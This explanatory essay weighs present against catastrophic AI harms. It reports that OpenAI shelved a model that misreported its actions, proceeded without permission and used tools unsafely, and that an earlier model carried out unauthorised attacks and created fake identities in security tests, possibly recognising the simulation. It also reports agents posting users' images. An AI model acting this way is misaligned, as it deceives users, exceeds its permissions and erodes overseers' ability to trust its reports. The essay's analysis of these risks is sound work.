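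In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, and in some did not accurately disclose what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model also continued with tasks without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe.

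OpenAI gave up a product launch over these results, which makes them hard to dismiss. But the published accounts rely on a single *Wall Street Journal* report and do not include how often the model misreported its actions or how much worse it was than its predecessor.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at completing complex tasks, which could make its false reports more dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant fails at 10 of 100 tasks and reports 8 of those failures, so its user does not know about 2. A new version fails at only 5 but reports only 1, so she does not know about 4, twice as many as before. The new version still seems much better to her, because it claims success on 99 tasks instead of 92.

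A driver can at least check what the car is doing by looking through the windscreen, while someone who asks an assistant to cancel a subscription may see only the assistant's message that it has done so.

Consumers never received GPT-6.1 Astra, which was found to be more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra that same month, and it had also behaved deceptively when the UK's AI Security Institute tested it before release in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. It sometimes created fake identities to deceive software developers in the simulation.

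The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and said the model might have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. The model deceived simulated outsiders, so the tests do not measure how often it misleads its user.

Related behaviour has affected real ChatGPT users. OpenAI found more than 50 cases in which its agents, models that carry out tasks using other software, had posted users' images on photo-sharing websites (Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*). If the users had not agreed to this, it breached their privacy. It would also be deception if the agents had told them the images were still private, but Engadget does not report that they did.

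Deception by models has already been recorded. OpenAI has observed false reports in its own tests, and at least one consumer chatbot has told a user that it was human. But none of these accounts identifies a consumer who was harmed because an assistant misreported its own work.

### Which harms should come first

People who accept all this evidence can still disagree about where governments and researchers should direct their effort.

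#### Proven harms

The argument for addressing present harms first is that investigators know who suffered and often what might have helped. For example, NHTSA linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse of Autopilot, and a carmaker could update its software to lock inattentive drivers out of such a system for longer. Similarly, a chatbot company could stop its characters from claiming to be human. Regulators can also measure whether such changes work, which is much harder for a danger that has not yet arisen.

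A *Nature* editorial made a similar argument about AI in general, calling for "Serious discussion about actual risks, and action to contain them". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. Its title suggests that a large enough disaster may deserve attention even if it is unlikely. A one in 1,000 chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as 1,000 certain deaths. But a probability like one in 1,000 may be little more than a guess, whereas investigators can count deaths that have happened.

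The argument for prioritizing present harms would be stronger if cheap safeguards clearly reduced crashes or distress, or if work on distant risks were taking money from those safeguards. It would be weaker if the remaining harms proved expensive to prevent.

#### A warning about more capable systems

Another view is that the present cases matter most as a warning. Drivers stopped watching the road because the car usually drove well. People have more reason to stop checking a more capable system, and they will probably give it more important work.

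Suppose, using invented figures, that a new system makes a tenth as many errors as the old one, but its users are less vigilant and miss 50% of them instead of 5%. Each missed error also does ten times as much damage because the work matters more. The more reliable system then does ten times as much damage overall (0.1 × 10 × 10).

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways in which existing and near-term AI could affect existential risks, including human extinction, that come from other sources. According to the paper, AI could also help people address these risks. Many other scenarios of AI catastrophe assume a system with at least human-level general intelligence.

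The comparison with drivers is the weak point. A driver has a few seconds to react and usually nobody to check for mistakes, whereas a bank can require two employees to approve a payment. The warning would be more convincing if studies showed that organisations cut back their checks faster than their systems improved, or that released assistants often misreport their work. If organisations kept checking just as carefully, Autopilot crashes would be a poor basis for predicting what will happen to them.

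#### Few harms compared with use

A more optimistic view is that the recorded harms are few for products so many people use. The Autopilot recall alone covered two million cars, and companion apps have hundreds of millions of users. Exaggerating the danger also does harm. If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, people who avoid them out of fear run a greater risk. A lonely person who deletes a companion app after reading about a death may lose real comfort.

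This argument depends on a rate of harm and a measure of benefit, and good figures for either are scarce. The small number of known cases may partly reflect poor reporting.

Comparing audited crash rates for similar drivers on similar roads, with and without driver assistance, could settle much of the argument about cars. Long trials could do the same for companion apps. But even a large average benefit would not justify a harm that companies could easily avoid, such as manipulative replies when a user says goodbye.

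These views often support the same measures. Better driver monitoring would protect today's drivers and could also help engineers learn how to keep people attentive to more capable machines. The disagreement is sharpest when money or official attention is limited.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics of warnings about extinction often say that the warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

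Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be.

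The headlines about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than catastrophe.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold for significance. The larger third study found a rise of 0.11 points, which was not significant. Judging by the published p-value, the true effect there could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large distracting effect is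 therefore unlikely, at least in that study, but the title's "do not distract" is slightly stronger than the mixed results support.

Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". That is a fair summary for people who have just read a few headlines, but the experiments did not test the effect of months of news coverage. The immediate risks in the experiments were mostly ones such as bias, misinformation and job losses, so the results do not show whether reading about long-term risks would make people worry less about driver assistance or companion apps.

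#### Money and laws

The dispute is about institutions' decisions as well as individual opinions. A foundation could move grants from work on present harms to work on extinction risk, or a parliament could spend its time on one instead of the other, without any change in public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi's main results do not cover such decisions.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyses the distraction argument step by step and suggests that ChatGPT may explain both the rush of investment in AI and the growing concern about extinction, in which case the concern need not have caused the investment. But it accepts that talk of existential risk could distract people if that talk was very abstract, dealt only with systems that do not exist, and played down current harms.

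There is little sign that the harms AI was already causing were neglected after prominent researchers and executives began to warn publicly about extinction in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more speculative dangers. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" rose after the warnings. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year.

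The British government's AI Safety Summit that November provided some evidence on the other side, since three of its four roundtables on risk concerned subjects related to existential risk. But an international summit may naturally focus on dangers that cross borders and leave local ones to national governments.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, has since said that he "was wrong about the distraction argument". He thought fears of distraction had proved unjustified for both public policy and individual opinions. He also thought that campaigners on the two kinds of risk had often helped each other, despite their reluctance to work together.

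None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. The Algorithmic Justice League, for example, might have received more money. The grants also went to groups concerned mainly with bias and similar harms, so they are weak evidence about funding for research on cars, toys or companion apps.

More recent events suggest that governments can attend to both recorded and predicted harms. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower AI development, and by early November the British government was investigating the toy rabbit. To find out whether work on catastrophic risks takes resources from consumer protection, researchers would have to compare how many investigators regulators assign to consumer products before and after they take on that work.
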